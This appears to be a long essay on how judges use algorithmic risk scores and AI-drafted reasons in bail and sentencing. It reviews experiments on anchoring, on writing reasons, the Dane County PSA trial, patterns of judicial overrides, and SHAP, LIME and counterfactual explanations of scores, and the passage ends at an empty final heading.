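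Experiments with working judges give the realists some support. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, the same war-crimes case that other researchers later gave to GPT. Each judge received one of two opposing precedents. The researchers also varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which should have made no legal difference. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges were more likely to convict the unsympathetic defendant. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, points out that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent, law and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

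With so few judges, a modest effect of precedent could easily have escaped notice. But Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found nearly the opposite pattern in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. The Chinese judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, and precedent appeared to have a significant influence on them, but they rarely mentioned it in their reasons. The American judges had written about precedent even though it apparently did not influence them. Both groups gave the kind of reason that their legal system accepts.

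*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports further experiments, which found that Chinese judges can use a range of legal techniques to justify a decision influenced by an improper factor. A reader would see only competent legal argument. As in *Teskey*, the stated reasons can fail to reflect how the decision was reached, even if nobody is lying.

The realists' claim does not hold in every case, though. In Harris County, when researchers could not explain a decision from the data, they usually found the explanation in the magistrate's brief notes. Those notes may be incomplete, but they fit the decisions better than any decision tree did. Written reasons seem to mix real grounds with respectable substitutes, and it is hard to tell from a single opinion how much of each it contains.

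### When the conclusion arrives first

If judges often start from a hunch, a score or a draft can supply it. Other people in the courtroom have long done this. Dhami cites an earlier English study in which magistrates agreed with the prosecution's request 95% of the time. In Dhami's experiment, the checklists of about a fifth of the magistrates included the prosecution's request. Agreement does not prove influence, because prosecutors may ask for what they expect to get.

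Experiments can separate the pull of a supplied answer from the information it carries by making the answer worthless. The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants first said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 3 chose about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 chose nearly eight, although all of them had seen the dice fall and had no reason to think the number meant anything. This effect is called anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls a later judgment towards it. A risk score carries some information, so a judge has more reason to be influenced by it.

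In a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, a high number brought incriminating arguments to mind more readily. This suggests that an anchor affects which parts of the case a person thinks about, as well as the final figure.

Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon (1999) observed a related process in American students, who rated several arguments in isolation and then decided a libel case in which those arguments conflicted. By the time they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to favour the side they chose, and a case that had looked balanced now looked one-sided. Simon later called this coherence-based reasoning. The evidence supports the conclusion, but the emerging conclusion also changes how strong the evidence seems. Because the students reached their conclusions themselves, the experiment does not test whether a conclusion supplied early by an outside source would start the same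 process, though it plausibly could.

Suppose the judge in Person A's case reads "high risk, do not release" before opening the file. The missed hearing now looks like proof of unreliability. Without the label, the judge might have wondered what went wrong that day. The facts are the same either way, and the judge can sincerely claim to have considered all of them.

Automation bias is a different failure, in which the person does not properly examine the other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The students had much less training than a judge, and their instruments showed the right answer, which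 the evidence at a bail hearing seldom does. The parallel is closest for facts a judge could check in a minute, such as whether the officer entered the right number of missed hearings.

People may also not notice that they don't understand an answer. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People feel sure they know how a zip or a tax policy works until they are asked to explain it. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people online to rate how well they understood the way an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average rating was 3.96, but it was 3.03 among other participants who first had to explain the process in detail. Someone in a state of cognitive disconnection may therefore not notice it until a lawyer asks them to explain the answer.

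Of these four experiments, only the one with dice involved legal professionals, and its case was invented, so nobody's liberty was at stake. The effects may be smaller in real courts, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Writing as a check on the decision

Courts already guard against mistaken first impressions by making judges write down their reasons. The judges in *R.E.M.* thought that writing makes a judge more careful, and Katz and Zamir add that a judge who must show the reasons to others has more incentive to follow the law.

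Judges speak from experience of an opinion that "won't write". Liu quotes the American appeal judge Patricia Wald, who said that it was not so unusual for this to make a judge change the reasoning or even the result midway through writing. Richard Posner, another appeal judge, thought that a judge who does not write loses a link between the unconscious and the pen.

Liu tested the idea on 145 serving judges at training classes in Zhejiang Province. They read about a woman who drove after three robbers and negligently hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defence and, if so, what sentence to give. Some also read that she was a corrupt official and that the stolen money was a bribe. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, which had no bearing on self-defence.

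Liu then had one group of judges decide straight away, another write their reasons first, and a third wait a minute before they could enter a decision.

| Procedure | Average sentence if told of the bribe | Average sentence if not told | Difference | Confidence in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years | 71.6% |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years | 64.4% |
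| Wait a minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years | 65.7% |

When judges wrote first, the effect of the bribe fell by about three-quarters. These judges were also less sure of themselves, which Liu interprets as a conflict between their first reaction and their second thoughts. But the groups were small, with only about two dozen judges in each half of the group that decided straight away. The reduction from writing was only marginally significant, and the reduction from waiting fell just short of marginal significance. Conviction rates did not differ significantly under any of the procedures.

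In a second case, used as a control, a man stole from his co-workers, and some judges learned that he had recently been released from prison for an earlier theft. Under Chinese law, judges should count that against a defendant. The information added roughly a year to the sentence under all three procedures. Writing therefore seems to have weakened the influence of a fact that should not have counted, but it did not make judges ignore unfavourable facts in general.

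In a separate experiment, Liu varied only whether judges gave their verdict before or after writing their reasons. In the case they decided, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured a pedestrian, and the law required more compensation than he could easily afford. The order made a large difference. Of the 44 judges who gave their verdict first, 14 ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote their reasons first. Liu treats the stricter result as legally correct, though a reader who thinks courts should leave room for mercy may not see it as an improvement.

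A judge who sees a ready-made recommendation before writing has the conclusion before the reasons, and that order did worse in Liu's compensation case. Spamann and Klöhn also had American federal judges write their reasons after deciding, and those reasons left out the defendant's character. A duty to give reasons will probably do less good if the judge has already settled on an answer, wherever it came from.

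If the one-minute wait works about as well as a written explanation, the benefit may come from thinking the case through, with writing as one way to make people do it. Liu leans towards this view but calls the evidence inconclusive. If it is right, a judge who forms a provisional opinion before opening the risk score or the draft might keep most of the benefit with very little extra effort, and a court could easily try this.

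### Handing over the pen

Many judges tell a law clerk the result and then edit the opinion the clerk drafts. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), the published version of the Zhejiang research, adds an experiment that imitates this arrangement. Delegating the reasons reinforced the judges' biases. This is the closest evidence here on what might happen when judges ask a language model to draft. It is still indirect, because the experiment modelled clerks, who can tell the judge that the argument fails.

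A language model will usually draft a justification for whichever decision the judge asks it to support. It can write tidy paragraphs for detaining Person A, based on the missed hearing and the pending charge, or equally tidy ones for release, based on youth and weekly check-ins. A judge writing alone might have struggled to justify one of these decisions and taken that as a warning that the argument was weak. The model's draft removes the difficulty, and with it the warning, though the argument may still be weak.

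The judge can read the draft critically, and some will. But someone writing a judgment has to find a reason for each step, while someone reviewing one has to notice when a reason is missing from prose that seems complete. If the draft also proposes the result, the judge's first impression comes from the draft too, and the effects of anchoring and delegation could add up, though no experiment described here tests that combination.

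Liu notes that American judges write formal reasons for only a small proportion of their decisions. Writing takes time, and both courts and litigants have an interest in speed. A judge who would otherwise only tick a box may think more about the case when reading and correcting a machine's draft. The loss of reasoning is greatest in cases where the judge would otherwise have written the reasons.

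### Is a human judge any easier to understand?

The evidence on judges gives defenders of algorithms a good argument. If magistrates misreport what influences their decisions and appeal judges leave out what influenced theirs, it is not obvious why a risk score should have to meet a higher standard. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people find judges easier to understand than algorithms largely because of an illusion.

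Their test extended the experiment on explaining an algorithm. Some participants rated their understanding of how a judge assesses a defendant's risk, and others rated their understanding of how an algorithm does it. Half of each group had to explain the process first. The researchers repeated the design for job interviews and medical scans, with about 400 online participants each time.

| Who makes the assessment | Understanding, rated at once | Understanding, rated after explaining |
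|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

At first, people felt that they understood the judge much better than the algorithm. When they had to explain how each reached a decision, their ratings of their own understanding fell by more than two points for the judge and less than one for the algorithm, leaving the two nearly level. The recruiter kept a lead of 0.8 points over the algorithm, so people may be partly right in some fields to feel that they understand humans better.

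Bonezzi and colleagues think people look into their own minds and assume a judge's mind works the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that ordinary people find it very hard. Participants then rated how well they understood the way either a judge or an algorithm makes this assessment, before and after explaining it. Among those told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was hard, ratings for the judge fell by only 0.48. Changing people's confidence in their own ability changed how well they thought they understood the judge, but had no clear effect on their sense of understanding the algorithm.

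The experiments are well designed and help explain public reactions to the *Loomis* case, with which the paper opens. But all the participants were members of the public. A defence lawyer who has appeared before the same judge fifty times may have good reason to feel they understand that judge. The trees from Harris County suggest that such a lawyer could learn quite a lot, since most of the magistrates were fairly consistent in their own decisions.

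The paper also says that judges have no obligation to explain how they make decisions. They don't have to disclose their private thoughts, but they do have to explain many of their rulings, as *Nwokoro* showed. Participants in these experiments had to explain how a judge's mind works, which differs from explaining the stated basis of a ruling.

Manchanda and colleagues also call judges black boxes, and they argue that a simple published formula is easier to inspect, test and correct than a person. This is persuasive for a score whose points anyone can add up, but not for a secret score or a language model's draft. The researchers themselves say that criminal courts should avoid black-box formulas altogether.

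For those less open systems, the better defence of human judges is that the parties can respond to a judge's reasons and doubts during a hearing. If the judge says the missed hearing is a worry, A's lawyer can explain that A was in hospital, and the judge can change his or her mind on the spot. A printed label gives the lawyer no such chance, although the lawyer can still try to persuade the judge to look past it.

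A judge is also answerable for the reasons for a decision in a way that a system is not. This is useful even if the stated reasons don't fully reflect what led the judge to it, because an appeal court can still overturn the decision if those reasons are bad. It is less useful against the kind of bias Liu and Li describe, where the stated reasons are acceptable.

Reasons can also bind a judge in later cases. A magistrate who writes that a missed hearing does not count because the defendant was in custody has given the next defendant in that position something to cite. This may not constrain magistrates much in practice, at least in busy courts. In Harris County, the same magistrate decided similar cases differently about a quarter of the time, and one magistrate's decisions hardly predicted a colleague's. A published points formula would be far more consistent, since two people with the same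 recorded answers always get the same total. But it would give both of them two points for a missed hearing even if one had been in custody that morning and the other had simply stayed at home.

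## Do judges follow risk scores or overrule them?

Experiments suggest that a ready-made answer can pull a person's judgment towards it. Studies of American courts have found that judges who see a risk score agree with it more often than judges who don't, but the difference is mostly modest. Judges often depart from the recommendation (an "override"). It is much harder to find out whether they understand what they are accepting or rejecting.

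A man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for attacking his fiancée, appeared before court commissioner Brian Asmus in Dane County, Wisconsin. He had already missed a court date. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended a signature bond, a promise to return that costs nothing up front. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The man came to court two months later but missed his sentencing that October, according to PBS Wisconsin.

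Asmus evidently gave the recommendation some weight, but a single hearing cannot show whether he would have released the man without it. Fortunately, the county was running a randomised trial at the time.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the commissioner received the printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job or family, and prosecutors sometimes added more about the arrest or criminal record.

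The best-known results cover 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the algorithm's advice with the judge's decision, treating each as a choice between a signature bond and cash bail.

| Advice and decision | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
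|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Advice cash bail, decision signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Advice signature bond, decision cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

In the trial's own table, commissioners agreed with about 70% of recommendations in cases where the printout was withheld from them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure as the rate at which judges followed advice they had received. A commissioner who imposed cash bail equally often, but on people picked at random, would still have agreed with the advice about 57% of the time, because commissioners and the advice both usually favoured a signature bond.

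Showing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points, a net change of roughly one decision in eighteen. The advice mainly changed who got cash bail. The share of people who got it hardly moved, from 25.2% to 25.6%, which helps explain why Imai and colleagues report little overall effect on decisions.

Commissioners overruled harsh recommendations much more often than lenient ones. When they had the printout, they gave a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail. They overruled only 70 of its 613 recommendations for a signature bond.

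### Measuring mistakes nobody can see

Following the advice more closely helps only if the advice is right. A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, or imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither without it. Researchers can count the first kind but not the second, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

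Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Let G be the share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Some of them get one (S), and the rest get cash bail unnecessarily (U), so

G = S + U.

Because the case number decided who was in which group, G should be the same in both, apart from chance. It follows that

U(with printout) − U(without) = S(without) − S(with printout).

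Researchers can count everything on the right-hand side. In the figures that Imai and colleagues published, 494 of the 943 people in the group without the printout (52.4%) got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 503 of the 948 in the group with it (53.1%). Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points with the printout. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%.

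Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the facts of each case and found no significant change in either kind of mistake, whether they counted missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also found no clear sign that the printout made commissioners better at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

Following every PSA recommendation would probably have made things worse, because the advice was harsher than the commissioners' decisions and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. How much this matters depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed hearing or a violent arrest, a value judgment hidden in any cut-off. The data support the commissioners' decisions over the advice if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. The data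 did not support the advice over the commissioners' decisions at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the commissioners.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The full data show a clearer effect, at least for people with high scores. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of the drop in signature bonds was matched by a rise in cash bail of $500 or less. Lawyers on both sides could also see the printout, so part of the effect may have come through their arguments.

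Yet the rate of new criminal activity was almost the same, at 28% with the printout and 27% without. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at sorting people by risk in Dane County, since those with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. The kind of bail people got may also have made little difference, since they estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of people.

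If the second explanation is right and bail decisions rarely change what people do, outcomes would look the same whether commissioners followed the score blindly, used it wisely or ignored it. The lack of an effect on crime is therefore weak evidence of how they used it. The shift in their decisions is better evidence, and it rules out both complete deference and complete indifference to the score.

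### Kentucky and Virginia

In other courts, the influence on judges can be stronger, and it can fade. Kentucky bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Albright used this difference as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an account of the research, stresses that decisions changed even when the underlying risk predictions did not.

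Learning from the score alone does not easily explain this result, because the recommendation gave judges no new facts about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the system's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. Such a judge may follow the recommendation without any opinion on its accuracy.

Virginia introduced a risk score in sentencing in 2003, mainly to divert low-risk people from prison. In an early version of their research, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But they also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the final version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they conclude that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

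Judges there departed from the advice in consistent ways. Employed or married defendants tended to get lighter sentences than their scores implied, while Black defendants tended to get longer ones. Judges were also lenient with young people, even though youth is one of the better predictors of reoffending. This need not be a mistake, because a young person may be more likely to reoffend but also less to blame, and a sentencing judge has to consider both. The racial pattern is harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias may explain it.

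Judges may have overruled some low-risk scores they agreed with because local alternatives to prison, such as treatment programmes, were missing or inadequate. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (2018), a survey of Virginia judges by John Monahan, Anne Metz and Brandon Garrett, found that a strong majority supported considering the risk of reoffending. A strong majority also thought the local alternatives to prison were inadequate at best.

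Laboratory studies had already suggested modest effects. In a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that advice made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's own. The advice also affected Black and white defendants differently when their risk was high. The participants were not judges and their answers did not affect anyone's liberty, so the court studies deserve more weight.

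In a 2019 review of 22 observational studies, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found more encouraging results. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts and agencies used risk tools, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But the reviewers rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial is a better guide to the effect of a score alone.

### Which judges overrule well

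If judges often overrule risk scores, it matters whether they pick the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail decisions in an American city and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them picked cases to override no better than chance. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

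According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers then studied what the better judges were doing by searching the case reports for details the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. Adding these details made the better judges' decisions easier to predict, but not the weaker judges'. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address did little to predict whether someone would misbehave. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people, and the findings are promising but not yet strong enough to guide other judges.

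Angelova and colleagues' result seems to clash with Dane County's, where the commissioners did better than the advice. The two studies examined different places, and one looked at all decisions while the other looked at cases in which judges departed from the algorithm. The quality of the tool also matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that rated how well each separates people who fail from people who don't. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge with good information about the case can reasonably disagree with such a tool quite often.

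There is a serious case that judges override risk scores too often. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail records and simulated its use in court. They estimated that following the model could reduce crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges in those cases had released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. No court put the simulated decisions into practice, but the results suggest that a stronger tool might deserve more deference than the PSA.

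*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges varied widely in how often they followed a tool's recommendation to release a defendant. About 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed it released over three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. This suggests that many of the overrides kept people in jail without improving safety.

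Judges in that study often departed from the advice because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. They may have done this deliberately, or they may have been double counting. In the invented bail score, Person B gets two of his five points for an earlier violent conviction. A judge who sees only the total of 5 may set stricter conditions because of that conviction, believing that this corrects the score when the score already includes it. The records of the decisions don't show whether a judge made this mistake or carefully concluded that violence deserves more weight.

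### What happens to the printout

Sociologists and others who interviewed judges or watched them work have found that judges ignore risk scores for reasons the statistics miss. Angèle Christin observed American criminal courts for *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) and found a gap between how managers hoped risk scores would be used and how people used them. Legal professionals put off using the tools, criticised them openly or gamed them. Gaming complicates any count of how often judges and scores agree. If an officer adjusts the answers until the score looks right, the score will agree with the officer, and perhaps with the judge, for reasons that have little to do with the formula.

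Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing score, which some called "useless" or "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this to ordinary causes rather than distrust of algorithms. Counties had different habits about pre-sentence reports, and the sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition. Judges were also poorly informed about the score, and any who hardly knew what it was for ignored it without really rejecting it.

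Sino Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) describes judges relying on scores when the scores helped them get through cases or justify a decision, and setting them aside otherwise. So a judge's mention of a score is weak evidence that it affected the decision. In Eric Loomis's case, the trial judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools in ruling out probation. Those reasons don't show whether the sentence would have been different without the score.

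Elections can also change how often judges agree with a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges probably had more to lose from releasing the wrong person before the vote, and it is unlikely that they understood the algorithm better then.

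### The same agreement from different judges

The rate at which judges agree with risk scores doesn't show why they follow or overrule them. A judge who agrees with a score may have reached the same conclusion independently, wanted protection from blame, or accepted the score without thinking about it. One who overrules it may have spotted an error or misunderstood what the score already includes.

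Suppose two judges each see 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong.

| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70% | 80 |
| Judge Y | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 58 |

Judges X and Y have the same agreement rate and the same number of overrides, but Judge X accepts correct recommendations much more often than wrong ones. Judge Y accepts seven in ten of both kinds, and would do better by accepting every recommendation.

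Even Judge X may not understand the score. X might know a lot about the defendants and agree with the advice when it matches X's own view. Suppose the judge in Person A's case releases A because A is only 22. The override is informed if the judge knows that youth added two points and thinks it should count in A's favour. If the judge instead assumes that the score overlooked A's age, the override rests on a guess about a formula the judge cannot see. The release may be right in both cases, but in the second it would be right by luck. Only the first judge could explain to the prosecutor why the score should not count here.

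Busuioc argues that accountability requires examining how the system reached its result separately from the role that result played in the human decision. The Dane County trial provides good evidence about the result's role in commissioners' decisions. It provides much weaker evidence about whether they understood how the system reached the result, because everyone in the printout group got the same kind of printout.

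To separate informed from uninformed reliance, a study would need working judges and realistic simulated cases. The researchers would record each judge's provisional decision before showing any score. They would then randomly assign some judges to see only the label and others to see the points behind it. Some scores would contain a mistake that a careful reader could catch, such as a missed hearing that never happened. The cases would have to be simulated because nobody should plant errors in a real defendant's file. Judges who understand the score should change their minds more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and the difference should be larger for those who can see the points.

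The researchers would also have to test what the judges know. They could ask which fact raised the score most, or whether the score would change if the defendant were a year older. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people tend to overrate their understanding, so asking judges how familiar they are with the tool would not be enough. Repeating the test after a year would show whether judges learn the tool's weaknesses or just get used to it. None of the court studies described here measured all of this, and most were designed to answer other questions.

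### Are American scores a fair test?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk scores. They take the declining influence of Virginia's score as a reason to worry less about automation bias, though they want longer studies. Their conclusion seems right for American bail and sentencing scores, since judges have overruled nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

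How far this conclusion extends is less clear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi themselves note that good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. The PSA is easy to resist because its formula is public, its advice isn't binding, and the Dane County printout listed the facts behind the score. Commissioners also heard from two lawyers and could see the defendant. A secret score, or a persuasive draft judgment from a language model, would be a harder test of whether judges resist algorithmic advice.

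Institutions can also make disagreement harder. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to classify the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and its results can inform decisions about release. Staff may change its risk level, but AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reported in 2021 that they very rarely do. They may be deferring to the system, but they also supply many of the answers it uses, so they may agree with the result because it reflects what they already thought of the prisoner.

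The Dutch experience with OxRec is more worrying. Probation officers used the tool for about seven years, and any disagreements they had with its score did not expose its swapped formulas. This does not prove that they deferred to the score, since they may often have overruled it in their own advice.

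## Do explanations of a score help its users check it?

The Dutch probation officers who used OxRec saw its results but had almost nothing to check them against. The usual remedy is to explain the score, either by listing how much each fact contributed to it or by stating what change would have altered it (a counterfactual). Developers can also avoid the need for either explanation by using a model simple enough to read.

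The invented bail score is simple enough to try all of these by hand. Person A is 22, has a pending charge and once missed a hearing, so the total is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, just enough for "high".

### Three ways to explain five points

A list of contributions for A could repeat the points, but software usually uses a more elaborate method. A very common one is SHAP. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had downloaded SHAP's code 193 million times by February 2024. SHAP relies on Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. In effect, the software adds the facts about a person one at a time, measures how much the output changes at each step, and averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

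SHAP needs a starting point, usually the average score. Suppose 30% of defendants are under 23, 50% have a pending charge, 40% have missed a hearing and 10% have a violent conviction. The average score is then 2.1, and SHAP divides the 2.9-point difference between that average and A's score of 5 among the factors. Age gets a larger share than the missed hearing, although both add two points to the score, because fewer defendants are under 23 than have missed a hearing. If the comparison group contained only people under 23, A's age would contribute nothing.

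The list changes again if the software explains the label instead of the total. If A's three facts are added one at a time, in any order, to someone with none of the four, the label turns to "high" only with the last one, because no two of them reach 5 points. Each fact comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

| Fact about A | Points | Contribution compared with the average defendant | Share of the label "high" |
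|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 23 | 2 | +1.4 | 1/3 |
| Pending charge | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |
| Earlier missed hearing | 2 | +1.2 | 1/3 |
| No violent conviction | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Every column is correct, but a judge who sees the middle column will think the pending charge hardly mattered, while one who sees the last column will think it mattered as much as any other factor.

Counterfactuals have a similar problem. If A had not missed the hearing, the total would be 3 and the label "moderate". A would also be moderate without the pending charge, with a total of 4, or at age 23, with a total of 3. The choice of which one to print can steer the reader. The missed hearing draws attention to A's conduct, the pending charge to an unproven accusation, and age to something A can't help. A defence lawyer would probably want the judge to see the counterfactual about age, which a vendor worried about age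 discrimination would probably not want shown.

Software often picks the change that is "nearest" to the real person, but someone has to decide whether being a year older is nearer than having a charge dropped. Some programs print several counterfactuals, which is fairer but gives people more to read. Sometimes no single change is enough to lower the label. A person with all four facts has 7 points and would stay high risk if any one fact were removed. Removing any two would lower the label, and there are six such pairs, each a true counterfactual.

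A readable model avoids this selection. Anyone with the points table can work out all the lists and counterfactuals above, and what score somebody else would get. A's lawyer would know which facts to check and which weights to challenge.

### When nobody can read the model

A machine-learned score has no such table, so developers often fit an explanation to it afterwards. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) describes how one popular method, LIME, does this for a program that matches court documents to precedents. LIME deletes words from a document thousands of times, records how the program's output changes, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the words that remain. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. For one precedent they included "2015", which does not appear in the precedent's wording, so a lawyer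 might want to know why the year affects the match.

The weighted sum is a second model, though, and it can misrepresent the first. Suppose a complex score starts everyone at a 20% risk of failure and adds 30 percentage points only for people under 23 who have missed a hearing. A's risk is 50%, and Shapley values attribute 15 of the added points to age and 15 to the missed hearing. Then A's lawyer proves that the missed hearing was a clerical error. The list implies that A's risk should fall to 35%, but the score would return 20%. A judge who relied on the list would overestimate the corrected score by 15 percentage points, even though every number on the list was calculated correctly.

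LIME's reliance on a sample of altered inputs is a further weakness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that LIME's explanations can vary greatly, and found SHAP more stable in its own comparison.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* checks whether the highlighted items reproduce the prediction on their own and whether the explanation includes everything that pointed to it. The misleading sheet that attributed A's label to the pending charge and the missed hearing would fail both checks, since those facts add up to only 3 points and the sheet leaves out age. But a judge with only the sheet can't run these checks, because they require access to the model.

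The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build readable models instead. An explanation that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record.

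Her one-sentence rule for Broward County predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that the rule treats an 18-year-old man worse than an 18-year-old woman, and can object to it.

Some critics reply that complex models can be more accurate. People often base this view on the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, but it compared a machine-learned model with judges, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a good points table would have lost. State and colleagues raise the separate problem that even a formally interpretable model can be too complicated for the people it affects.

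The evidence that fits Rudin's argument least well comes from experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a small, clear model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected information overload. In court, however, a lawyer is paid to look for the mistake, and an expert can spend a week looking. Rudin's argument therefore seems strong for court scores, most of which are already simple formulas, but a busy judge with a readable score may still miss an obvious error.

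### Checking or just agreeing?

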